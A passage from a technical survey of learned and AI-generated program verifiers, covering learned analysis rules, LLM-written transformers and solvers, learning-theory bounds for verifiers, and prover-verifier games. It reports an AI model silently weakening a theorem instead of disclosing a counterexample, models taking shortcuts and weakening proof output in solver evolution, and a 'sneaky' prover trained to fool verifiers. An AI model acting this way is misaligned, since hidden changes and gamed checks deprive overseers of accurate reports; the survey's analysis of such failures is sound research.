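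For the function "call", the learner started with 26 examples and needed 372 counterexamples to reach a tree with 18 branches. The final tree for the second analysis, which identifies where a program creates new objects, had 135 branches. One handles the expression "new Object(obj)", which looks as if it creates an object but returns the existing one.

The researchers also tested whether more data could replace the oracle. They applied every available edit to every training program, producing a dataset about a hundred times larger than the one built from counterexamples. A tree trained on the large dataset was unsound in 29.1 percent of the cases in the small one. The tree trained on the small dataset was about 99.9 percent precise on the large one and returned "any object" in the remaining cases. The 29.1 percent overstates how often the first tree would fail on ordinary code, because the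 small dataset is full of deliberately awkward programs, but a sound rule must handle those programs too.

The oracle can find only failures that its edits produce, so a search that finds none is still a kind of test and not a proof for all programs.

### Proving each rule for all inputs

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Provably Sound Side Channel Analyses* (Wang, Sung and colleagues, 2021) added a prover to this kind of learning. Its tool, GPS, looks for leaks in cryptographic software. The power a processor uses can reveal the values it handles, so programs hide a secret bit, key, by combining it with a random bit, r, using exclusive or (⊕). This operation gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, so r ⊕ key is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the key is. This protection can fail by accident. In (r ⊕ key) ⊕ (r ⊕ b), the two copies of r cancel, leaving key ⊕ b.

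The learned analyser labels each variable as uniformly random, independent of the secret, or unknown. An unsound rule would label a leaky variable as uniformly random or independent of the secret. In simplified form, one learned rule labels the XOR of two values as uniformly random if the right-hand value is uniformly random and no random input contributes to both. People had not supplied the last condition as a feature. GPS constructed it when the existing features could not separate a safe variable from a leaky one.

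The prover compares each learned rule with rules that experts had already published. It tries to show that, in any program, whenever the learned rule labels a variable as safe, the expert rules imply the same label. If the proof fails, GPS gives the learner the combination of features that caused the failure as a counterexample. In the main example, all the rules passed after 11 rounds and 27 counterexamples. The training labels come from users, but a poor choice of examples affects only the analyser's precision.

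Learning is useful here because applying existing expert rules can be slow. A hand-written analyser took more than 45 minutes on some programs that the learned one finished in under five seconds. On 568 C programs, GPS matched the accuracy of two hand-written tools and was on average 300 times faster than one and 900 times faster than the other. GPS's guarantee depends on the expert rules being right, and the method works only in fields where someone has already written such rules.

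A mathematical definition of an operation can replace expert rules. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write abstract transformers for verifying neural networks. To prove that small changes to an image cannot change its label, for example, the verifier passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and needs a sound transformer for each operation.

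One of these operations is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, 1 from x = 3, and x/6 + 1/2 in between. The transformer receives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for x, and must return limits for the output and two straight lines that enclose the function between l and u. The difficult case is a range that includes both corners. In one attempt, Llama 4 Maverick used the line from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the upper and the lower bound. For l = −4 and u = 4, this line is x/8 + 1/2. The table compares it with a sound pair of lines.

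| x | HardSigmoid | Faulty line, x/8 + 1/2 | Sound lower line, (x + 3)/7 | Sound upper line, (x + 4)/7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.14 |

The faulty line is above the function at x = −3, so it is not a lower bound, and below it at x = 3, so it is not an upper bound. A verifier that used this line could exclude outputs the network produces and wrongly certify the network.

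A tool called ProveSound tests each candidate by using the SMT solver Z3 to check the transformer for every possible range at once, and returns counterexamples if the check fails. Gu and colleagues then score how wrong the candidate is. They sample points in the failing ranges, measure how far the function lies outside the bounds at each point, give more weight to points where the function is steep, and take the largest result. For the faulty line, the score is about 0.014 on the range from −4 to 4 and 0.023 on the worst of the three ranges in their example. The next prompt contains the candidate with the lowest score so far, along with that score and its counterexamples. The score only guides the search, so a sampling error cannot cause the system to accept an unsound transformer.

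There is also a proof that the search ends, but it assumes that every refinement lowers the cost by a fixed minimum amount. Nothing guarantees that a language model's refinements will do this, and the system stops after a set number of attempts.

GPT-5 found a sound HardSigmoid transformer without any counterexamples. GPT-4o needed several rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed more. Gu and colleagues ran each task several times and report the best run, so the results don't measure how often the models succeed. In a separate test with Llama 4 Maverick, removing the cost function left most of the transformers unsound.

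Soundness also did not guarantee useful precision. With the HardSigmoid transformer, the verifier certified between 13 and 100 percent of correctly classified images, depending on the network. For operations that already had hand-written transformers, the new ones were equally precise.

Z3 could not handle the smooth functions GeLU, ELU and Sigmoid, so the researchers checked those transformers by hand. Their description of the GeLU transformer wrongly treats GeLU as always increasing and takes the output limits from its values at l and u. GeLU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. For inputs from −2 to 1, the described limits would be about −0.05 and 0.84, which leave out the minimum. A transformer that follows the description is therefore unsound, and a solver able to reason about GeLU would have rejected it.

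These operations are also easier than those in ordinary software. Gu and colleagues chose neural networks partly because a network's variables stay within known limits, whereas program variables often do not.

### Learning only the choices that cannot be wrong

A sound analysis leaves many decisions open, such as how far to widen an interval, and learning can make them without changing the analysis's rules. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and adds 1 while x < 100. If the analysis widens [0, 1] straight to [0, ∞], it can prove only that x is at least 100 at the end. If it first tries a threshold of 100, it gets [0, 100]. The loop body never takes x out of that interval, so x must be 100 at the end.

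The choice of thresholds affects the analysis's precision and speed but not its soundness. With a threshold of 50, the analysis tries [0, 50], finds that the loop body can produce 51, and moves on to [0, ∞]. With every number from 1 to 100 as a threshold, it reaches the precise answer slowly. In both cases, it stops only when the interval covers everything the loop body can produce from values in that interval.

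Bielik and colleagues cite work by Cha, Jeong and Oh on learning such thresholds from a large body of code, and by Heo, Oh and Yang on learning which variables an analysis should relate. If the learner did not relate x to n in the running example, which adds 1 to x and 2 to y, the analyser would lose the fact x ≤ n and return "unknown" instead of "holds". Language models can also make such choices. Gu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wei, Zhang and Urban on using a language model to tune a sound analysis that tolerates the model's hallucinations.

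Hardware verifiers have the same division between rules and choices. IC3, a widely used algorithm for safety properties, keeps a series of formulas, where the i-th covers every state the circuit can reach within i steps. When the last formula covers a state that can lead to a bad state, IC3 looks for a condition that excludes it, and a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a formula over true/false variables can be satisfied) confirms that the condition is safe to add. When two neighbouring formulas become identical, that formula is an invariant that proves the property.

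IC3 doesn't specify the order in which to handle troublesome states, how general to make each condition, or how long to spend on simplification. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IC3-Evolve* that these decisions cannot make IC3 unsound as long as the SAT solver checks every condition. They had GPT-5-Codex improve these decisions by editing a simple IC3 program. One successful edit made the program skip formulas on which it had repeatedly failed to make progress. Together with two related edits, this reduced timeouts on 100 test circuits from 25 to 21.

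However, editing code is riskier than choosing a threshold, because an edit can remove or bypass one of the checks. In the same project, the model proposed a new way of cleaning up old conditions that would have solved nine more circuits, but the results failed an independent check.

### Checking a proof after every run

This independent check relies on evidence that IC3 produces with each answer. For "safe", the program has to output its invariant, which a separate tool tests. For "unsafe", it has to output a run that reaches a bad state, which a simulator replays. Miao and colleagues rejected any version that failed either check on any circuit it solved, however fast it was. Without valid evidence, no one could tell whether the clean-up edit's nine extra answers were right. Its failure does not prove them wrong, because a program can reach a correct verdict and still output a broken invariant.

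After 200 rounds of editing, the final version solved more circuits than the established tools, with 30 minutes per circuit.

| Tool | Circuits used during editing (100) | New public circuits (100) | Industrial circuits (302) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting program | 75 | 75 | 187 |
| Starting program, stronger SAT solver | 85 | 85 | 198 |
| ABC | 86 | 88 | 185 |
| rIC3 | 86 | 89 | 182 |
| IC3-Evolve | 92 | 94 | 225 |

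The second row is the fairest baseline because it uses the same stronger SAT solver as the final version. On the industrial circuits, all of the improvement over this baseline came from "safe" verdicts, which rose from 160 to 189, while "unsafe" verdicts fell from 38 to 36. A false "safe" is the more harmful error, so the evidence matters most for the verdicts that the editing added. A user gets a guarantee for a new circuit only by checking that circuit's invariant.

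*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to SAT solvers, which many verifiers use internally. If such a solver wrongly reports "unsatisfiable", the verifier can wrongly report that a property holds. The paper's system, SATLUTION, gave Claude models the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and let them rewrite it over 70 cycles. The solvers had to support each "satisfiable" answer with values that make the formula true, and each "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof in DRAT, a standard format that a separate program can check.

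The system's three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the formulas from the 2025 competition, which the system had not used for feedback. The competition's human-designed winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The researchers ran all five solvers themselves on faster hardware than the competition's. In the competition itself, the winner solved 327. The lead may be slightly inflated if the researchers picked their best three by their results on these same formulas.

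The checks caught four versions that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs and eleven that crashed on some formulas. In a preliminary experiment without the researchers' written rules, seven of 20 cycles failed. The models tried shortcuts such as guessing early that a formula was satisfiable, and some edits weakened proof production. Yu and colleagues report that none of the versions passing every check gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

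*SolSearch* (2025) describes a similar system that improved Z3's score on a standard measure of speed by 11 percent. An unsound edit to Z3 could be especially harmful because many guess-and-check tools rely on it to test their certificates.

### A solver with no human-written code

Those projects improved existing programs. Janota and Olšák (2026), in *LLM2SMT*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a new SMT solver and wrote none of its code themselves. The solver handles formulas about equality and unspecified functions. The only fact it may use about such a function f is that equal inputs give equal outputs, so "a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b)" is unsatisfiable whatever f is. The model implemented a published algorithm for this kind of reasoning and connected it to CaDiCaL, an existing SAT solver, so the new program still runs human-written code.

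The first version of the solver could not handle "and", "or" and "not". A later one sometimes reported satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable. The researchers had the model write a generator of random formulas, then compared its solver's answers with those of an established solver. This exposed many such errors. With three minutes per formula, the finished solver solved 7,468 problems from a standard collection. Z3 solved 7,500, and cvc5, another established solver, solved 7,494.

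One of the model's ideas worked especially well on problems that contain a chain of choices. The first choice might be "either x₀ = y₀ and y₀ = x₁, or x₀ = z₀ and z₀ = x₁", the next links x₁ and x₂ in the same way, and so on. The formula then states that the two ends of the chain differ. A solver that tries the combinations one by one has 2ⁿ to check for a chain of n choices. The researchers described this difficulty, and the model wrote a step that looks for equalities common to both options of a choice. The first choice implies x₀ = x₁, the second implies x₁ = x₂, and so on, so the two ends must be equal, which contradicts the statement that they differ.

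Janota and Olšák asked the model to make the solver prove each "unsatisfiable" answer by writing a file for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This was the hardest part of the project. The model struggled to work out which steps the file had to spell out, and the researchers had to write an example proof themselves for the chain problems.

The two published accounts of the solver's Lean proofs differ. The project's blog post, *We Built a Competitive SMT Solver with Zero Human-Written Code*, lists verified Lean proofs among the solver's features and counts 3,969 attempts. In the paper, Janota and Olšák write that full proof production appears to be beyond the model, and the outcomes they list add up to 4,169 attempts. Both report that Lean confirmed 285 answers, about 7 percent of either total. In 2,244 of the failures listed in the paper, Lean's automatic reasoning could not complete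 a step, and in the other 1,640 Lean ran out of time or another resource. No failure revealed a wrong answer, but these answers remain unconfirmed. A verifier that accepted "unsatisfiable" only with a Lean proof would return "unknown" for the other 93 percent.

The 285 proofs also depend on the solver translating the original formula correctly. The solver writes the formula into the Lean file as a list of axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If a bug in the solver added an axiom that isn't in the formula, Lean could confirm a contradiction that the formula doesn't contain. A complete check would also compare the axioms with the original formula.

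SATLUTION's task was much easier because its solvers started from programs that already produced DRAT proofs. Newer models would probably write Lean proofs better than Sonnet 4.6, and solver developers have designed proof formats that suit this work better than Lean.

### What it costs to prove a whole procedure

If someone proved the solver's own code correct, users would no longer need a proof for each answer. The proof of the code would have to cover every input and every part of the code. The best evidence on how much work this takes comes from compilers, which translate programs into another language. A proof that a compiler preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates has to cover every program, as a soundness proof does.

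Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that one step of the CertiCoq compiler is correct. This step names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x), then compute f(a)". The model wrote about 7,800 lines for the proof checker Rocq in about 96 hours, partly unattended. Human experts had spent several months on a 5,300-line proof for a closely related step, and one of them had tried to prove the naming step by hand but set it aside as too complex.

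The comparison does not measure how much faster the model is at the same task, because the human proof required a new technique and the model had that proof as a template. When the researchers first asked the model to complete an abandoned partial proof of 1,200 lines, it stalled. Paraskevopoulou also guided it throughout, without recording how many hours this took. A learned verifier based on a new idea would have no such template, and the model's proof covered one step of a compiler, which is a small part of a complete system.

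The most serious problem was that the model changed what it was proving. The experts' proof had also covered programs that run forever, by showing that a translated program takes at least as many execution steps as the original, so an endless program stays endless. This is false for the new translation step, which can reduce the number of execution steps. One simple function call takes three before the translation and two after it. The model found this counterexample, but instead of reporting it, the model removed the requirement from the theorem and proved what was left. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker theorem is true. The change was noticed only during work on the final theorem, which now covers only programs that terminate.

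A model that proves a verifier sound could leave a language feature or a type of property out of the theorem or its definitions without disclosing it. The proof would pass, but the verifier could still give false "holds" verdicts. People can guard against this by reading the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are much shorter than the proof, though reading them well takes expertise. In one case, a model's first version of the main theorem left out a condition that the proof needed, and the model corrected this only after researchers pointed it out.

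### Does code written by a model count as a learned verifier?

All these systems count as learned if the term covers any procedure that comes from training or from an AI model, but they are learned in different senses. Bielik and colleagues' rules come from examples, as in ordinary machine learning. A language model wrote the code in IC3-Evolve and SATLUTION, and benchmark scores determined which versions were kept. Selecting programs this way can favour one that exploits a gap in the tests, as the rejected clean-up edit did. LLM2SMT is closer to conventional programming, since the model followed a published algorithm and fixed its mistakes.

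Whether a verification procedure can be proved sound depends more on its form than on whether a person or a model wrote it. A rule or a program has an exact meaning, so a solver or a proof assistant can reason about it. No one has a comparable way to prove that a large network approves only correct programs. However, a network can be used to produce something that can be proved, as Gu and colleagues did when they used one to write a short formula and then proved the formula.

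But readable code helps only if people read it. An expert can inspect a tree with 18 branches, but SATLUTION's changes added more than 10,000 lines. Yu and colleagues write that the new parts are so entangled that it is hard to measure what each one contributes. Janota and Olšák inspected their solver's code only minimally. Users of such programs have to rely on the evidence that comes with each answer, much as they would with a neural network that proposes certificates.

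## What can learning theory guarantee without a formal checker?

A formal checker can test an argument only if it is written in the checker's language. Language models more often explain in ordinary English why a program is correct, and no solver can check such an explanation directly. A learned verifier could judge it instead, and learning theory describes to what extent training examples can guarantee that the verifier's judgements are right.

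The basic notion is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which assumes that the training examples are independent random draws from some population and that the verifier will later face new draws from the same population. A PAC guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned verifier is wrong on at most a share ε of new examples. "Approximately" refers to ε, the error rate we tolerate, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that the training sample was unrepresentative.

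*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to verifiers that check step-by-step reasoning. Each problem comes with a trace, a list of reasoning steps. Given the problem and the steps so far, the verifier outputs yes if the latest step follows from what precedes it. It accepts the trace if it outputs yes at every step. Otherwise, its first no marks the first faulty step.

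The paper is about reasoning in general, but its scheme also applies to arguments about programs. The running example adds 1 to x and 2 to y while x < n. A trace for it might have the steps "y = 2x at the start", "the loop body preserves y = 2x" and "so y = 2n at the end". A perfect verifier would accept the first two steps and reject the third, because nothing in the trace shows that x equals n at the end.

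The learner picks its verifier using a known class H of candidates. The main results assume that H contains a verifier, h*, that judges every step of every trace correctly.

### Three goals and their price

Balcan and colleagues study three goals. The table shows how many examples are enough for each when H contains 2^20 (about a million) candidates and every tolerance is 1 percent.

| Goal | Training data | Enough examples |
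| --- | --- | --- |
| Low error on random traces | Random traces, each marked with its first faulty step | About 1,850 traces |
| On most problems, accept every correct trace and no faulty one | Random problems, each with all its correct traces | About 1,850 problems |
| Never accept a faulty trace, and accept most correct ones on most problems | Random problems, each with one random correct trace | About 7.3 billion traces |

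The guarantee of low error has a short proof. The learner outputs any verifier in H that gets every training trace right. A verifier with a true error rate of at least ε gets m random traces right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). At most |H| verifiers are that bad, so the chance that any of them passes is below |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

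With |H| = 2^20 and ε = δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 100 × (13.86 + 4.61), or about 1,850. Doubling the size of the class adds only 69 traces. For infinite classes, a similar bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

A verifier with a 1 percent error rate is still unsound, and the bound on that rate covers only traces like those in training. A language model that rewrites its argument after every rejection soon produces traces the bound does not cover.

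The goal in the table's middle row deals with rewritten arguments by covering every possible trace for a problem. For each training problem, a trusted source supplies all the correct traces, which the learner arranges in a tree that branches wherever there is more than one correct next step. Every faulty trace leaves this tree at some step. If the set of possible steps is finite, the learner can list every step that leaves the tree and use each one as an example of a faulty step. A verifier that gets all these examples right rejects every faulty trace for that problem, including those that nobody has ever written. The earlier calculation then applies to problems instead of traces, so the verifier may still accept a faulty trace on up to 1 percent of new problems.

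This goal suits a solver that follows a fixed rule and so produces one trace per problem. It is a poor fit for English arguments about programs, because people can reword and reorder a valid argument in many ways, and the verifier has to reject every version that the trusted source did not supply. Listing the wrong steps is also impossible in practice, since even a step of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^50 possibilities.

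### Accepting only what every candidate accepts

Full soundness needs a different way of learning. The learner sees only correct traces and keeps every verifier in H that accepts all of them. It then accepts a new trace only if all the remaining verifiers accept it.

This rule is sound because h* accepts every correct trace, so training never removes h*. If all the remaining verifiers accept a new trace, h* does too, and the trace is correct. The argument doesn't involve ε, δ or any population of traces, so it covers traces an adversary wrote to fool the verifier. It holds even with no training data. Soundness comes entirely from the assumption that h* is in H, and the data only reduce the number of correct traces the rule rejects.

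That reduction can be very slow. Balcan and colleagues prove that (1/(ηε))(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) traces are enough to accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct traces on all but a share ε of problems. This bound grows linearly with the size of the class, |H|, rather than with its logarithm, which is why the table's last figure is in the billions.

For some classes of verifiers, no learning method can avoid this growth. Suppose the possible traces for a single problem fall into |H| groups of equal size. Each verifier rejects only one group, and only one group is faulty. A correct training trace clears its own group, which rules out only the verifier that rejects that group. After |H|/4 traces, at least three quarters of the groups are still uncleared. A verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must accept many of these uncleared groups, and the chance that the faulty group is among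 them is at least one in three. With 2^20 verifiers, 262,144 traces would not be enough.

Other classes are much easier. Suppose there are 20 possible proof rules, some of them invalid, and H contains one verifier for each set of rules that might be the valid ones, which again makes 2^20 verifiers. The learner accepts a trace if every rule in it has appeared in some correct training trace. The number of examples needed grows with the number of rules, 20, instead of the number of verifiers, 2^20, because combining any two verifiers (accepting only what both accept) gives another verifier in the class. However, the learner has to recognise which rule each step uses, which is easy in a formal language but hard in English. The class in which soundness takes few examples therefore looks much like a formal checker with a few rules whose validity is unknown.

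The method belongs to an older theory of learning with one-sided error, in which a learner may make only one of the two kinds of mistake. Balcan and colleagues compare their rule to the closure algorithm, which Natarajan studied in 1987. They also mention selective classification, which goes back to Rivest and Sloan's 1988 work on learners that may answer "I don't know". Such a learner can answer yes or no when all remaining candidates give the same answer, and abstain when they disagree. If the class contains a perfect candidate, neither definite answer can be wrong. These answers resemble a program verifier's "holds", "fails" and "unknown", but a no about a trace shows only that the argument is faulty, and the program may still be correct.

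### Could the class contain a perfect verifier?

If the verifier has to judge a program without an accompanying argument, we can't assume that a class of neural networks contains a verifier that is always right about properties such as termination. No procedure that always finishes can correctly decide these properties for every program.

Judging the steps of an argument is easier. A proof checker does it perfectly for formal steps, and a large enough network could in principle imitate a checker on traces of limited length. For English steps, the assumption that some verifier agrees with all the labels also requires "follows from" to have an exact meaning. Experts can disagree about whether an argument may skip the case n = 0 or assume that no overflow occurs, and no verifier can agree with conflicting labels.

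A network with one billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so with ε = δ = 0.01, the low-error bound would require about 1.1 trillion labelled traces. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, and a test on held-out traces can measure a trained network's average error whatever the size of its class. But such a test can't guarantee soundness as the unanimous rule does. With so many settings, at least one will almost always accept all the training traces and reject the new one, so the unanimous rule would reject almost every trace outside the training set. Ordinary training instead picks one network that fits the data, and that network may accept a faulty trace that h* would reject.

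Enlarging the class H of candidate verifiers makes it more plausible that it contains a perfect one, but makes unanimity harder to reach. Balcan and colleagues give an example of a small class, in which H is a handful of existing language models. For ten models and tolerances of 1 percent, about 115,000 correct traces would be enough, provided one of the ten is perfect. If none is, they can all accept the same faulty trace, and experiments on other tasks show that language models share many of their errors.

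The assumption fails more obviously when every model rejects at least one correct training trace, so that none remains. Taken literally, the rule then accepts everything, because "all remaining verifiers accept" is true when there are none. An implementation would have to reject everything in that case.

Balcan and colleagues also analyse classes that contain no perfect verifier, but the guarantee is weaker. The learned verifier's error rate is at most ε above that of the best verifier in H, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. By their calculation, about 383,000 traces are enough for 2^20 candidates and tolerances of 1 percent. If the best candidate is wrong on 2 percent of traces, the learned one may be wrong on up to 3 percent, and any of these errors may be a false acceptance.

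### Trading one kind of mistake for the other

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that traces come from a fixed population. The verifier judges traces one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. After each judgement, an expert reveals the first faulty step, if there is one. The paper counts two kinds of mistake separately over the whole sequence. The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it places the first fault too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake when it places the first fault too early or reports one where there is none.

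If soundness and completeness mistakes count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake removes at least half of them, so a class of 2^20 candidates allows at most 20 mistakes. A verifier that may never make a soundness mistake can accept only when all remaining candidates accept. Each of its completeness mistakes may remove only one candidate, so in the worst case it makes |H| − 1 mistakes, where |H| is the number of candidates in the class.

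Between these extremes, the verifier has a budget of soundness mistakes. The table applies the paper's general bound to any class of 2^20 candidates.

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Total mistakes, at most |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

The drop in completeness mistakes can be even steeper. Suppose exactly one of n traces is faulty and nobody knows which. A sound verifier has to reject each trace until the expert approves it, so it may make n − 1 completeness mistakes. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake can accept every trace and be wrong only about the faulty one. For the class of proof rules, though, requiring perfect soundness adds no mistakes. In another class, built from d-dimensional vectors, the total number of mistakes has no limit unless the verifier may make at least d − 1 soundness mistakes.

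The researchers also assign a penalty to each kind of mistake. In the example with one faulty trace, the lowest total penalty that a verifier can guarantee is the smaller of the penalty for one soundness mistake and n − 1 times the penalty for a completeness mistake. With SV-COMP's penalties for termination (32 points for a wrong "terminates" and 2 for a needless "unknown"), accepting everything gives the lower total when there are more than 17 traces.

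The budget has a serious weakness for program verification because it limits how many false acceptances occur while an expert checks every judgement, but not when they occur. If the expert leaves before the faulty trace appears, the verifier will accept it later and can keep accepting it because no one corrects the mistake.

The paper's main application is to improve a weak generator of arguments. The generator proposes a step and tries again if the learned verifier rejects it. Suppose each proposed step is correct with probability 1/2 and an argument needs 20 steps. Without a verifier, the whole argument is correct about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten independent tries per step, the generator completes a correct argument about 98 percent of the time. If it runs out of tries, the system answers "I don't know".

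With an imperfect verifier, the chance of a wrong argument depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, while its completeness mistakes mostly lead to more "I don't know" answers. If the verifier's learning method never makes a soundness mistake, the system never produces a wrong argument. This guarantee again requires a perfect verifier in H and an expert who can label the steps during training.

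Those labels have to cover what happens after the learned verifier makes a mistake. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that starts proposing a particular faulty step once the verifier has wrongly rejected a correct one. A perfect verifier never makes that mistake, so a verifier trained only on recordings of a perfect one never sees the faulty step and doesn't learn to handle it.

### A learned prover and a fixed verifier

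Interactive proofs avoid the need to learn a sound verifier. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering its questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines soundness to mean that the verifier's chance of accepting a false claim stays below a fixed limit for every prover, however much computing power it has. An interactive argument is a weaker version that guarantees this only for provers that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

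Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. They call the result a self-proving model. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 answers 6 and adds the equation 6 = 18 − 12. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true, a test that no wrong answer can pass, whichever model gives it. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can exceed 6.

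Many interactive proofs use random questions and accept a false claim with probability at most s. If s is 1/2, requiring the prover to pass 20 rounds lowers this probability to below one in a million. This works because the bound holds for every false claim and every prover, and the verifier draws new random questions each round. Repeated votes by a language model offer no such guarantee.

The learned model's own guarantee holds only on average over random inputs. If the verifier accepts its answers on a share β of them, the answers are correct on at least a share β − s, where s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. With β = 95 percent and s = 0.1 percent, that is 94.9 percent. On the remaining inputs, the verifier may reject the model's answer, which leaves the user without a verified one.

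Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. It can imitate recorded conversations that the verifier accepted, or generate its own and learn from the ones the verifier accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Their proof that imitation works assumes that the quantity being maximised has no local peaks below its maximum, an assumption that is generally false for large networks. If training goes badly, the model convinces the verifier less often, but the verifier remains sound, just as a wrong guess at an invariant does not make guess-and-check unsound.

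An interactive proof also requires a prover that can convince the verifier of every true claim, and this requirement is the obstacle for programs. Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They cannot exist for "this program never fails an assertion" over all programs in a general-purpose language, because that question is undecidable. Systems with finitely many states fit the theory better. *iSMC* (2026) uses interactive proofs to certify the answers of a model checker, a tool that analyses all the reachable states of such a system.

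### Training the prover and the verifier together

When nobody knows how to write a sound verifier, researchers can try to train one against a prover. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do this in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. They hope the verifier learns to require evidence that the prover can supply only when the correct answer is yes.

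Soundness then depends on which strategies the prover and verifier have when training ends. Their strategies are in equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. If the verifier sees the problem first, it can commit to the right answer and ignore the evidence. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, before seeing the problem, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores all messages, so the prover has no reason to send useful ones.

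In the best versions of the game, the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the problem, and the prover then gives its best response. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of these versions is sound and complete. A verifier using a worse strategy could switch to a perfect one, and the prover would respond with correct proofs. The argument assumes that the verifier has a perfect strategy available, much as Balcan and colleagues assume that h* is in H.

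In one toy experiment, the networks had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover learned to send the location of the plus. The researchers then froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by directly optimising the messages. The verifier's yes answers were right 100 percent of the time under the first attack and 99 percent under the second, so direct optimisation found some false evidence that the verifier accepted. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover failed completely under both attacks. Anil and colleagues warn that systems may behave unexpectedly if people use them before training has reached an equilibrium.

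Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) played a similar game with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people with limited time judged its solutions less accurately.

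Kirchner and colleagues prove that soundness and completeness are equivalent to an equilibrium of their game, but only if the prover can use any strategy. Real language models can use only some strategies, and the researchers note that no theorem guarantees that training will find an equilibrium efficiently. In their experiments, they therefore replaced soundness with a low rate of false acceptances under a limited set of attacks. Their definition also covers only provers from the same family of models, so it gives no guarantee against a stronger model released later.

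Using this game for program verification would also require correct labels for the training programs, which are hard to get for termination. After training, the verifier would have to judge programs and arguments from provers it hadn't encountered before. No known method can confirm that a large network has reached an equilibrium, because that would require showing that no possible argument could make it accept a faulty program. Failed attacks are evidence of robustness, but a better attack may still succeed. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model acting as the verifier may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the limit of its ability. The paper therefore doesn't claim formal soundness for its question-and-answer method and tests only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

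## How far can the final checker be trusted?

A fixed checker makes a learned guess safe only if the checker is right, along with everything it takes for granted. Engineers call all of this the trusted base. For the program that adds 1 to x and 2 to y while x < n, and then asserts that y = 2n, the trusted base has four parts:

- The code of the checker and its solver. If Z3 wrongly reports that no state violates a condition, the checker accepts a false invariant.
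- The model of the language and the machine. The proof treats y as a mathematical integer, but a 32-bit y overflows once n reaches 2^30, or about a billion.
- The translation of the program into formulas. A tool that turned x < n into x ≤ n would verify a different program, which ends with y = 2n + 2.
- The specification. If someone wrote the assertion y ≥ 0 by mistake, the proof would succeed without showing that y is twice n.

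Tests can miss faults in any of these parts. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the answers of untrusted solvers. The project needed an exact definition of AIR, the language the Rust verifier Verus uses for its solver queries. Four of six independent reviews rejected the definition, although the project's own validator reported full success every time. One reviewer constructed a symbol that two parts of the system interpreted differently, which caused the system to certify a query it should have rejected.

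### Wrong proofs from established verifiers

UAutomizer's eight wrong proofs in SV-COMP 2025 were discovered because the organisers knew the right answers, but often nobody knows them. In the 2023 competition for neural network verifiers, the tool Marabou reported a proof for every task in one group, and no other competitor could find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

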